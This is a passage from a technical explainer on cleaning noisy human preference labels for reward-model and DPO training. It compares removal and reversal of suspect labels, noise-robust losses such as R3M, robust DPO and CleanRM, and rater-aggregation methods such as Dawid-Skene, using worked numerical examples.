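| Harmful suggestions in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Reversing a label is appropriate only when the comparison was simply mislabelled. If both answers help a burglar, reversing the label trains the model to prefer the other harmful answer, while removing the comparison keeps both out of training. The percentages are rough, because the first column is based on at most 40 comparisons and the annotators all worked in the researchers' own laboratory, but the difference between 64% and 2% is too large for this to matter much.

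The first column also helps explain an exception in PrefCleanBench. On HH-RLHF, reversal did better than removal when the committee was unanimous, with an average reward of 6.842 against 6.278. Plain mistakes are most common in those cases. Under the majority rule, which also admits more doubtful cases, removal did better. A developer could reverse the unanimous cases and delete the other suspects, but PrefCleanBench does not include that combination.

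Yeh and Li found a further reason when they read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had passed. Many of the flagged comparisons had poor prompts. Some users had only greeted the model or asked a vague question, and others had requested product descriptions without supplying data. The answers were often generic or made up. A new label can't repair a comparison like that. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so reversing them created errors.

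The training procedure probably adds to the damage. Yeh and Li first fine-tune the model to imitate the chosen answers, so reversing a label trains the model to imitate the answer that was previously rejected. Their experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of the reversed comparison in DPO.

Wang and colleagues got a better result from reversal. The reward model's accuracy on the validation set improved when they reversed the labels of the 20% of comparisons with the lowest reward gaps. This is compatible with PrefCleanBench. If GPT-4's 16% agreement with the labels at the very lowest gaps is a fair measure of their accuracy, reversal corrects about five of those labels for each one it makes wrong. Their reward model was also not trained to imitate the newly chosen answers. Their main comparison of four methods did not include removal, so the experiment shows that reversal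 can work better than leaving the labels alone, but not that it works better than deleting the comparisons.

Developers have alternatives to removing or relabelling suspect comparisons. *PLC-DPO* adds a third category for ties, and other methods leave the data intact and correct for errors in the loss. Developers can also ask people to re-examine the comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that performance improved after it restored discarded comparisons with new annotations, and it cautions that a discarded pair is not necessarily wrong or useless. It did not verify the recovered data closely, but it could not get satisfactory results from automatic curation alone and credits much of its success to human annotators.

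### How far to trust the benchmark

Reward-gap removal had a win-tie rate of 0.680 on UltraFeedback, although the average reward fell from 4.109 to 3.889. The win-tie rate counts ties as successes, so a model can score above one half while losing more often than it wins. For example, 28% wins, 40% ties and 32% losses would give a rate of 0.680. In PrefCleanBench, the average reward fell in 30 of the 52 combinations, and the win-tie rate was above one half in 24 of those 30. Majority-vote reversal had a win-tie rate of 0.550 on PKU-SafeRLHF, while its average reward halved. The 77% win-tie rate that Yeh and colleagues report for their own cleaning method calls for the same caution.

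The collapse on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to interpret. Reversal cannot be the whole cause, because unanimous-vote removal lowered the average reward almost as far, to 3.273. The majority also rejects every comparison that all six models reject, so unanimous-vote removal deletes only part of what majority-vote removal deletes. Yet deleting the smaller set halved the average reward, while deleting the larger set raised it by a third. Yeh and Li do not explain this. Two other reward models also gave low scores to the model trained after unanimous-vote removal, so the cause is probably in the training rather than the scoring. Yeh and Li report no repeated runs, which would have shown whether training on this dataset is unstable.

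The methods also remove very different amounts of data. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026), which deals with data cleaning in general, reports that at low to moderate error rates most differences between methods disappear once they remove the same amount. PrefCleanBench does not control for the amount removed. Its two tag-based methods do not use the labels and keep only 6,000 prompts, about 4% of HH-RLHF, yet they raised the average reward on that dataset more than reward-gap removal did. Better prompts or less training can therefore improve the score even when no labels are corrected. A control that deleted the same number of comparisons at random would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

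Majority-vote removal held up well when Yeh and Li changed the training algorithm. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO and seven other algorithms on each of the four datasets, and the average reward rose in 30 of 32 cases. It fell from 6.920 to 4.305 on HelpSteer2 with CPO, and by a smaller amount on PKU-SafeRLHF with KTO.

Results varied more with the base model. With base models other than Llama3-8B, the average reward fell in five of the 16 cases, all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. It rose for every base model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Both datasets contain many prompts that invite harmful answers, so removing pairs in which both answers are bad may account for much of the benefit.

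A more basic problem is that the final judge is also a reward model. When a committee removes the labels it disagrees with, the remaining data match the committee's preferences more closely. A judge with similar preferences will then score the trained model higher, whether or not the deleted labels were wrong. Yeh and Li kept their main judge off the committee, but its preferences may still resemble the committee's. Yeh and colleagues note that high-scoring reward models typically learn from datasets such as UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets the committee cleaned.

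The two additional judges partly support the main judge's results. By both judges' scores, majority-vote removal also helped on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, however, one of them scored the model trained on the original data above those from all 13 cleaning methods. This judge belongs to the same family of reward models as a committee member, so one would expect it to favour the committee's choices. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones and found significant agreement, but they used only 50 examples, all from HH-RLHF.

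In Wang and colleagues' experiments, whether cleaning appeared to help depended on which validation labels were used. The reward model trained without cleaning did better than the cleaned versions on the original labels. On GPT-4's labels, its accuracy fluctuated and the cleaned versions did better overall. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to noise in the original labels, which is plausible, but the conclusion requires trusting GPT-4 more than the raters.

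Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may delete minority viewpoints. They also acknowledge that they cannot measure how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it discards. Simulations can provide some of these measurements because the researcher knows which labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the proposed method found 70% of the errors on easy comparisons, rising to 98% as the errors became more obvious. Between 83% and 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. However, its settings were chosen using clean data, which developers rarely have. In a harder simulation, where the errors followed a feature unrelated to the true preference, none of the methods recovered that preference once 40% of the labels were wrong.

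### The 10,000 comparisons after cleaning

In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons, the errors followed a pattern. Raters chose the wrong answer in 10% of the ordinary pairs and in 70% of the pairs that set a confident wrong answer against a hesitant right one. Suppose a developer trains reward models on these labels and deletes every comparison with a negative reward gap. If the models can distinguish the two types of pair, they predict the majority's choice in each, so the filter deletes the 10% of labels that are wrong in the ordinary pairs and the 30% that are right in the others.

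| Type of pair | Right labels deleted | Wrong labels deleted | Right labels left | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 800 | 7,200 | 0 |
| Confident wrong answer against hesitant right one | 600 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| All | 600 | 800 | 7,200 | 1,400 |

Removing the suspect labels lowers the overall error rate from 22% to 16%, but every label that remains on the confident-answer pairs is wrong. Before cleaning, the reward model scored the wrong answer in these pairs only 0.85 higher, because 30% of the labels favoured the right one. With those labels gone, nothing in the data limits the gap. Reversing the suspect labels instead would leave 2,000 errors among 10,000 comparisons, and every confident-answer pair would still be labelled wrongly.

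The usual accuracy test would hide the damage. If the developer also filters the test set, the reward model's agreement with the labels rises from 86% to 100%.

An outside committee can do better, provided it does not share the raters' bias toward confident answers. A perfect committee would delete all 2,200 wrong labels and leave the 7,800 right ones. A less reliable committee might be perfect on ordinary pairs but prefer the wrong answer in a share b of the confident-answer pairs, regardless of what the rater chose. After it deletes the labels it disagrees with, the confident-answer pairs have 1,400b wrong labels and 600(1 − b) right ones, so the right labels are in the majority only if b is below 30%. If b is 40%, the committee is right on 60% of these pairs, compared with 30% for the raters, but it still leaves 560 wrong labels and 360 right ones, and the reward model would still prefer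 the wrong answer.

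## Loss functions that discount or correct wrong labels

Deleting a comparison or reversing its label is an all-or-nothing decision. A developer can instead keep all the data and change the loss function, either to limit the damage from a wrong label or to make the errors cancel out on average. These losses differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand. Some need no flip rate, some need one rate for the whole dataset, and some need a separate rate for each pair.

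The losses are easiest to compare by the pull of a labelled pair, meaning how strongly the pair pushes the reward model to widen the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers. If that gap is g, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p = σ(g), and the pull under the ordinary loss is 1 − p. The pull is 0.05 when the model favours the chosen answer by 3, and 0.95 when it favours the rejected answer by 3.

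### Label smoothing

The ordinary loss treats every recorded choice as certain. Label smoothing replaces that certainty with a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a flip rate that the developer picks:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) + ε × loss(label reversed).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) traces the DPO version to a 2023 note by Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. It also says that Wang and colleagues used the same formula to train reward models.

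Smoothing mainly prevents overconfidence. When a pair has a single label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model large enough to memorise the pair can keep raising the probability it gives to a wrong label. The smoothed loss is lowest at p = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, that is a gap of about 1.4, and training shrinks any larger gap.

However, smoothing does not undo the errors. Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and that 20% of the recorded labels are flipped at random. The share of labels for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and ordinary training learns 0.74. Smoothing with ε = 0.2, which matches the flip rate, learns 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. The model still prefers A, but this value is further from 0.9 because smoothing in effect adds the same noise a second time. Smoothing also does little about outliers. When the model favours the rejected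 answer by 3 in log-odds, the label's pull on the model drops only from 0.95 to 0.75.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developer knows the flip rate, a different combination of the same two losses removes the error on average. Natarajan and co-authors derived this combination for ordinary classification in 2013, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan adapted it to preference data as robust DPO.

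Write L for the ordinary loss on a label and L′ for the ordinary loss on the opposite label. The aim is a corrected loss, C for the label and C′ for its opposite, whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Whichever label is true, the recorded one matches it with probability 1 − ε, which gives two equations:

(1 − ε)C + εC′ = L

εC + (1 − ε)C′ = L′

Multiply the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. C′ drops out, and since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

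C = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Apart from the scale factor, this differs from label smoothing only in a minus sign, but that sign reverses the effect. If a share q of the recorded labels favours A, training on C has the same average loss as ordinary training on a share of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For the example above, this gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, the true preference, and A's lead in score rises from about 1.0 to 2.2.

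By Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The correction also raises each comparison's gradient weight to 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), whether its label is right or wrong. This weight never falls to zero, so on a pair with one label the corrected loss decreases without limit as the gap grows. A model that can memorise individual pairs may therefore keep widening the gap in favour of every label it has seen. The errors cancel only if the model has to fit many similar comparisons with the same parameters.

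A known flip rate can also go inside the logarithm:

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that this loss is biased, because its average over the flips does not equal the loss on the true labels. With enough data, however, its minimum is still in the right place, since the bracket equals 0.74 when p is 0.9. It also handles outliers better. When the model strongly favours the rejected answer, the pull approaches zero, because a flip is then the more likely explanation of the label.

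Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews. A GPT-2 model continued the opening words of a review, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. This order follows from the formulas. When 40% of labels are flipped, a clear preference looks like a 60–40 split, so DPO barely changes the policy, and smoothing weakens the signal further.

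With a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning, the corrected loss again did best (0.94), ahead of smoothing (0.87) and the ordinary loss (0.78). On HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1, Llama-2-7B's win rate against the chosen answers in the data improved over the starting model by 46% with DPO, 39% with smoothing and 51% with robust DPO.

The researchers set the flip rate themselves in the film-review test. They suggest that developers tune it by cross-validation, but held-out comparisons contain little information about it. The corrected share is above one half exactly when the recorded share is, so with plenty of data, every value of ε below one half gives the same ranking of answers and predicts held-out choices equally well.

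### R3M gives each comparison its own outlier term

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid the flip rate altogether. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a few are outliers. Each comparison gets an extra number δ, which can account for a label that the scores do not explain. Training chooses the reward model and all the δ values together to minimise, for each comparison,

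−log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|.

The second part is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of δ and so tends to leave most δ values at exactly zero. The developer sets the penalty's weight, λ, between 0 and 1.

The best δ for a given gap follows from a short calculation. A negative δ increases both parts of the loss, so it is never worth having. Raising δ above zero costs λ per unit and saves 1 − σ(g + δ) per unit. If 1 − σ(g) is no larger than λ, the saving never exceeds the cost, and the best δ is zero. Otherwise δ should grow until the two are equal, which happens when g + δ = ln(1/λ − 1). Together, these cases give

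best δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − g).

Bukharin and colleagues give the same formula. Their algorithm uses it to compute δ, then updates the reward model with δ held fixed, so the pull of a comparison is 1 − σ(g + δ). This equals λ whenever δ is above zero. The pull is therefore the smaller of 1 − p and λ, and it never exceeds λ however badly the comparison fits. The trimming method of Mandal and colleagues instead gives the worst-fitting comparisons no pull.

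The next table compares the losses at three gaps, using a flip rate of 20% for losses that require one and λ = 0.5 for R3M. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

| Loss | Model favours the rejected answer by 3 | Model is undecided | Model favours the chosen answer by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
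| Flip rate inside the logarithm | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| R3M | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Capping the pull strengthens whichever preference most labels favour. In the example with 74% of labels for A, training settles where the two pulls balance, at 0.74(1 − p) = 0.26λ. With λ = 0.5, p is 0.82, which is closer to the true 0.9 than the ordinary loss gets. But R3M would also give 0.82 if there were no errors and 26% of raters honestly preferred the other answer.

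Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the true rewards as accurately as training on clean data, provided that the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. For example, 10,000 comparisons might contain 100 outliers and a million might contain 1,000, so the share of outliers falls from 1% to 0.1%. Ordinary carelessness does not meet this condition, because raters who err 10% of the time make 1,000 errors in the smaller dataset and 100,000 in the larger one.

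The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M, because its bound holds for ordinary training too. The theorem averages the logistic losses over all n comparisons but leaves the penalty unaveraged, with a weight of 1/n. For a single comparison, that is the same as λ = 1 in the formulas above. Since the pull is always below 1, a cap of 1 has no effect, so every δ is zero and R3M reduces to ordinary training.

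The evidence for R3M comes from experiments, three of which used simulated robots. Preference labels were computed from the true reward and then corrupted in one of three ways. They were random on close calls, gave too much weight to the end of a movement, or were reversed on the clearest cases. R3M earned a higher average return than the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, error type and error level. With errors on close calls, for example, the four-legged Ant trained with R3M reached 85% of the return it would have earned by training on the true reward, compared with 67% with the ordinary loss.

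Neither method performed well when many clear cases were mislabelled. When about a quarter of the labels were reversed, starting with the clearest cases, R3M reached 16–26% of the full return and the ordinary loss reached 8–21%. Many of the differences between the two methods are also small compared with the variation between the ten runs.

In their language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on human comparisons of summaries, without adding errors to the labels. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts per task.

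| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after deleting pairs with small or negative gaps | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

R3M gained about four points over DPO on both tasks. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are suggestive but not conclusive. Deleting suspect pairs, which requires training twice, did slightly better on summaries but worse than plain DPO on dialogue.

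R3M gave a non-zero δ to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues say this suggests that the summary data may contain more errors. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels of comparisons that had a non-zero δ, so δ does pick out suspect labels. But the percentages are poor estimates of the error rate, because δ is above zero whenever the gap is below ln(1/λ − 1), and the developer chooses λ.

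### When the flip rate differs from pair to pair

Raters find some pairs much harder than others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip rate for each pair instead of a single rate for all of them, without using any clean labels. Its method, FA-DPO, puts the flip rate inside the logarithm and predicts it from the two answers' lengths, how predictable their text is to the policy, and the scores the policy implies for them. A short warm-up phase uses the early policy to fit the flip-rate predictor, and training then alternates between the predictor and the policy.

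If the predicted rate for a comparison is above 50%, FA-DPO trains the policy towards the answer that the rater rejected. It can therefore reverse labels during training, which losses that use a single rate below 50% for all comparisons cannot do.

Xu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF in which the chosen and rejected answers differ more in quality. They made the flips depend on properties of the pair. The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked clean test pairs correctly.

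| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips added | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH_Golden, 20% | HH_Golden, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO did worse than plain DPO on both datasets, and on UltraFeedback it fell below chance. This is probably due to how the test flipped labels. A simulated noise model scored each pair and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold, so similar pairs tended to be flipped together. In such a group, most of the recorded labels are wrong, and a correction based on a single average flip rate makes the model more confident in those wrong labels.

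FA-DPO's performance hardly dropped, but the test favoured it because the simulated flips depended on the same kinds of properties that its predictor can use. Xu and colleagues restricted the predictor to length to make the match less exact. A simple rule about length can explain the errors only if the true preferences do not follow the same rule. If raters favour long answers, a model without clean labels cannot distinguish a rating mistake from a real advantage of long answers.

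The convergence proof for the flip-rate predictor has a related weakness, since it assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences accurately. The warm-up matters in practice too, raising accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% flips from 77–85% to 97–99%.

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, also works without clean labels. It uses optimal transport, which assigns a penalty to every possible match between two collections of points and finds the matching with the lowest total penalty. One collection contains answers with their recorded ratings, and the other contains answers with the reward model's predicted ratings. The penalty is low when the answers are similar in meaning and the ratings agree. SelectiveRM matches only a developer-set fraction of the data and trains the reward model to lower the penalty for those matches. Ratings that contradict the predictions for similar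 answers stay unmatched and have no effect.

This can remove isolated errors, but it relies on most ratings of similar answers being correct. When most raters make the same mistake, the correct ratings are the ones that don't match those of similar answers.

### How CleanRM uses a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the position that flip rates for individual answers are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". For example, suppose that 30% of the ratings for some type of answer are positive. The answers could all be bad, with raters wrongly approving 30% of them, or all good, with raters wrongly rejecting 70%, or 30% could be good, with raters making no errors. All three produce the same data, so collecting more ratings of the same kind cannot show which is true. CleanRM therefore requires a small set of labels that the developer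 trusts, for instance from an expert audit.

It works on single answers rated good or bad, such as likes in an app. Each answer x has two flip rates. The rate μ(x) is the probability that raters mark it bad if it is really good, and ν(x) is the probability that they mark it good if it is really bad. Pan and colleagues reuse the decomposition of the training loss from their earlier paper, now with two flip rates, and rearrange it to isolate the distortion that errors cause:

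distortion = average of [flip rate × (loss on the wrong label − loss on the true label)].

The flip rate here is μ(x) for good answers and ν(x) for bad ones. The distortion can be large even when errors are fairly rare. For a good answer that the model correctly gives a 95% chance of being good, a flip rate of 20% adds 0.59 to a true loss of about 0.05. To remove the distortion, CleanRM has to estimate the two rates for every answer:

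1. A small neural network reads an answer and predicts its μ and ν.
2. The method converts each recorded rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true one: (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). If both rates are 0.2, a positive rating becomes 1.33 and a negative one −0.33. These values are impossible as individual ratings, but they average out correctly. If 74% of the ratings are positive, the mean is 0.9.
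3. Optimal transport matches the answers with converted ratings to the answers with clean labels. The cost of a match is the difference between the two ratings plus the difference in meaning between the answers.
4. Training adjusts the network to lower the total cost. The predicted flip rates therefore move towards values that make the converted ratings resemble the clean labels of similar answers.
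5. The reward model then trains on all the noisy ratings with a corrected loss that uses these rates.

The corrected loss is the unbiased one from above, extended to two rates. Write L₁ for the loss if the answer is good and L₀ for the loss if it is bad. Then

corrected loss for a positive rating = [(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

corrected loss for a negative rating = [(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

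If the estimated rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1, the average equals the loss on the true labels. The proof that the estimates approach the true rates also requires clean examples of both good and bad answers close in meaning to each noisy one. If the clean set lacks some kind of answer, it gives no direct information about the label errors on answers of that kind.

In their experiments, Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in three datasets to good or bad, kept 5% as clean labels, and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

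| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best rival with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² and the lowest squared error of more than 20 methods on all three datasets. It did not have the lowest absolute error on any of them, although that measure favours predictions close to 0 or 1. Replacing the individual rates with a single rate removed most of the benefit. But that version also made μ and ν equal, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop comes from ignoring the differences between answers.

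Without any clean labels, SelectiveRM achieved 75% to 89% of CleanRM's improvement over ordinary training. This suggests that similar answers often had enough correct ratings to reveal the simulated errors. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about biases that most raters share. The clean labels were the datasets' original ratings, which in UltraFeedback came from a language model. CleanRM can recover those ratings but would also reproduce any bias in them.

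Even for HelpSteer, the smallest of the three datasets, 5% is more than a thousand ratings. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more clean labels levelled off at about 60% of that 5% share. With only a fifth of that share and a flip rate of 20%, R² stayed above 0.47. The test did not include higher flip rates.

Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train two policies and tested how safely they responded to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses 79% of the time after training with CleanRM, compared with 67% after ordinary reward modelling and 75% with TrainRef. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 52% to 70%. A refusal counts as safe, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. These tests did not check whether the policies remained helpful on harmless requests.

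Pan and colleagues leave the extension to comparisons for future work. They note that products can collect ratings of single answers more easily than comparisons, because users do not have to read two answers.

### The 10,000 comparisons with an average flip rate

The earlier example shows what happens when a developer corrects for the wrong rate. Raters there chose the right answer in 90% of the 8,000 ordinary pairs but in only 30% of the 2,000 confident-answer pairs. Suppose an audit finds that 22% of all labels are wrong, and the developer applies the unbiased correction with ε = 0.22 throughout. The corrected shares for the right answer are

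ordinary pairs: (0.90 − 0.22) / 0.56 = 1.21

confident-answer pairs: (0.30 − 0.22) / 0.56 = 0.14.

Both corrected shares should be 1, because every pair has one right answer. A share of 1.21 is impossible, and in training the loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows. The share of 0.14 does more harm, because the correction has lowered it from 0.30, further from the truth, and doubled the wrong answer's lead from 0.85 to 1.8.

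| Loss | Right answer's lead, ordinary pairs | Wrong answer's lead, confident-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Unbiased correction, ε = 0.22 | Grows without limit | 1.8 |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

None of these losses puts the right answer ahead on the confident-answer pairs. R3M increases the wrong answer's lead because its cap applies to labels that fit badly, which on these pairs are the 30% that are right. Smoothing shrinks the wrong answer's lead, but shrinks the right answer's lead on ordinary pairs even more.

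Knowing the separate error rates would solve the problem. With ε = 0.10, the corrected share on ordinary pairs is 0.80 / 0.80 = 1. With ε = 0.70, the corrected share on confident-answer pairs is (0.30 − 0.70) / (1 − 1.40) = −0.40 / −0.40 = 1. The denominator is negative because most of these labels are wrong, so a vote for the confident answer counts as evidence for the hesitant one.

The usual assumption excludes this solution. Chowdhury and colleagues, like most researchers on noisy labels, require ε to be below one half, so that labels are right more often than wrong. If raters choose the hesitant answer 30% of the time, it could always be right and they err 70% of the time, or it could always be wrong and they err 30% of the time. Both explanations fit the labels exactly, but only the second, which is false, satisfies the assumption. FA-DPO allows error rates above one half, but without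 clean labels, whether it reaches the true explanation depends on where training starts and what the model has learned from other pairs.

CleanRM's condition that μ + ν is below 1 is less restrictive, because it requires only that good answers get positive ratings more often than bad ones of the same kind. Suppose raters approve 90% of confident answers that are right and 70% of those that are wrong. Then μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.7, which sum to 0.8, so the correction works even though raters misjudge most of the wrong answers.

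The same idea would work for comparisons if the developer estimated one error rate for cases where the confident answer is right and another for cases where it is wrong. A random audit of 500 of the 10,000 comparisons would include about 100 confident-answer pairs, enough to put the 70% error rate between roughly 61% and 79%. The developer would have to examine those pairs separately, because pooling them with the other 400 would give only the misleading average of 22%.

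## Combining the judgements of several raters

A developer with a larger budget can ask several people to judge the same comparison and combine their choices into one label, most simply by majority vote. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters err independently and all have the same accuracy p above one half, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Adding two voters changes the outcome only if the majority led by one vote and both new voters side with the minority. When the lead is one vote, the new voters correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability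 p(1 − p)². Correcting a wrong majority is therefore more likely than overturning a right one when p is above one half, and less likely when p is below it.

Both effects occur in the example of 10,000 comparisons, where raters mislabel 10% of ordinary pairs and 70% of pairs with a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one. The table shows the error rate of the majority label, assuming that raters err independently within each type of pair.

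| Raters per comparison | Ordinary pairs | Confident-answer pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 78% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 84% | 17.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 92% | 18.5% |
| 101 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 20.0% |

Combining five raters lowers the overall error from 22% to about 17%, but raises the error on the confident-answer pairs from 70% to 84%. With more than five, the overall error rises again, because the error on the confident-answer pairs keeps growing while the ordinary pairs have almost no errors left to correct.

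Voting also makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. On the confident-answer pairs, a model trained on single labels scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher than the right one, and training on the majority labels of five raters increases that gap to 1.6. The developer can avoid this increase by training on all five labels separately, which preserves the 70–30 split, but the model still scores the wrong answer higher.

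### Why separate raters make the same mistakes

Raters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that secret votes are statistically independent. Voters share evidence, concepts and working conditions, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in arguably every courtroom, because the jurors' votes all depend on the same evidence. Raters are in a similar position. If an answer cites a plausible but nonexistent study, a hundred raters who read only that answer have no more evidence that the study is fake than one rater does.

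Across the whole example, raters are right 78% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 93% of the time, but the actual figure is 83% because the errors cluster in the confident-answer pairs. Within each type of pair, the errors are independent, but on one type raters are right only 30% of the time. The encyclopedia describes this as a general tension between independence and competence, and says the two assumptions almost never hold together.

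A weaker assumption can support the claim that larger groups do better, but not that they become infallible. Accuracy must be above one half by any given amount on at least as many questions as it is below one half by that amount. For instance, raters must be 70% accurate on at least as many questions as they are 30% accurate on. The earlier example does not meet even this weaker assumption, because raters are 30% accurate on a fifth of the pairs and 70% accurate on none.

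### How Dawid-Skene estimates accuracy without known answers

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Known-answer questions can reveal who is careful, but the developer has to write them and pay raters to answer them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate error rates from the labels alone. They wanted to combine medical records when several doctors had questioned the same patients and written down different answers.

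For comparisons, the method works as follows:

1. Guess the right answer to each comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by counting how often their choices match the guesses.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the estimates stop changing.

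The third step amounts to a weighted vote if each rater has a single accuracy a and both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand. Each vote has weight ln(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, which is more than the combined weight of five raters who are right 60% of the time (0.4 each). A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

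The full model also allows for raters who overuse a category. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often they choose each label for each true category. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. The first two choose category 1 for 75% and 65% of the items that belong there, but also for 40% and 30% of those that do not. The third chooses category 2 for 10% of category 1 items and 80% of category 2 items. The two possibilities therefore have relative weights of

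category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

Category 1 has a probability of 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, despite winning the vote.

Such adjustments help when raters differ in skill. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, compare methods on three datasets labelled by crowdworkers. Dawid-Skene reduced the error rate of majority voting from 34.9% to 30.0% on a document-search dataset, from 21.3% to 12.0% on bird images, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But a more elaborate model can also do worse than majority voting. One method that gives each rater a single accuracy had an error rate of 49% on the sentence test, about the same as guessing. All three tasks have correct answers, which many preference comparisons lack.

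### A case where the best rater gets the lowest score

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, 80 ordinary ones and 20 in which the confident answer is wrong. Ann and Ben choose the confident answer in all 20 of those pairs, and Cara never does. On the ordinary pairs, each rater makes eight mistakes, and no two raters make a mistake on the same pair.

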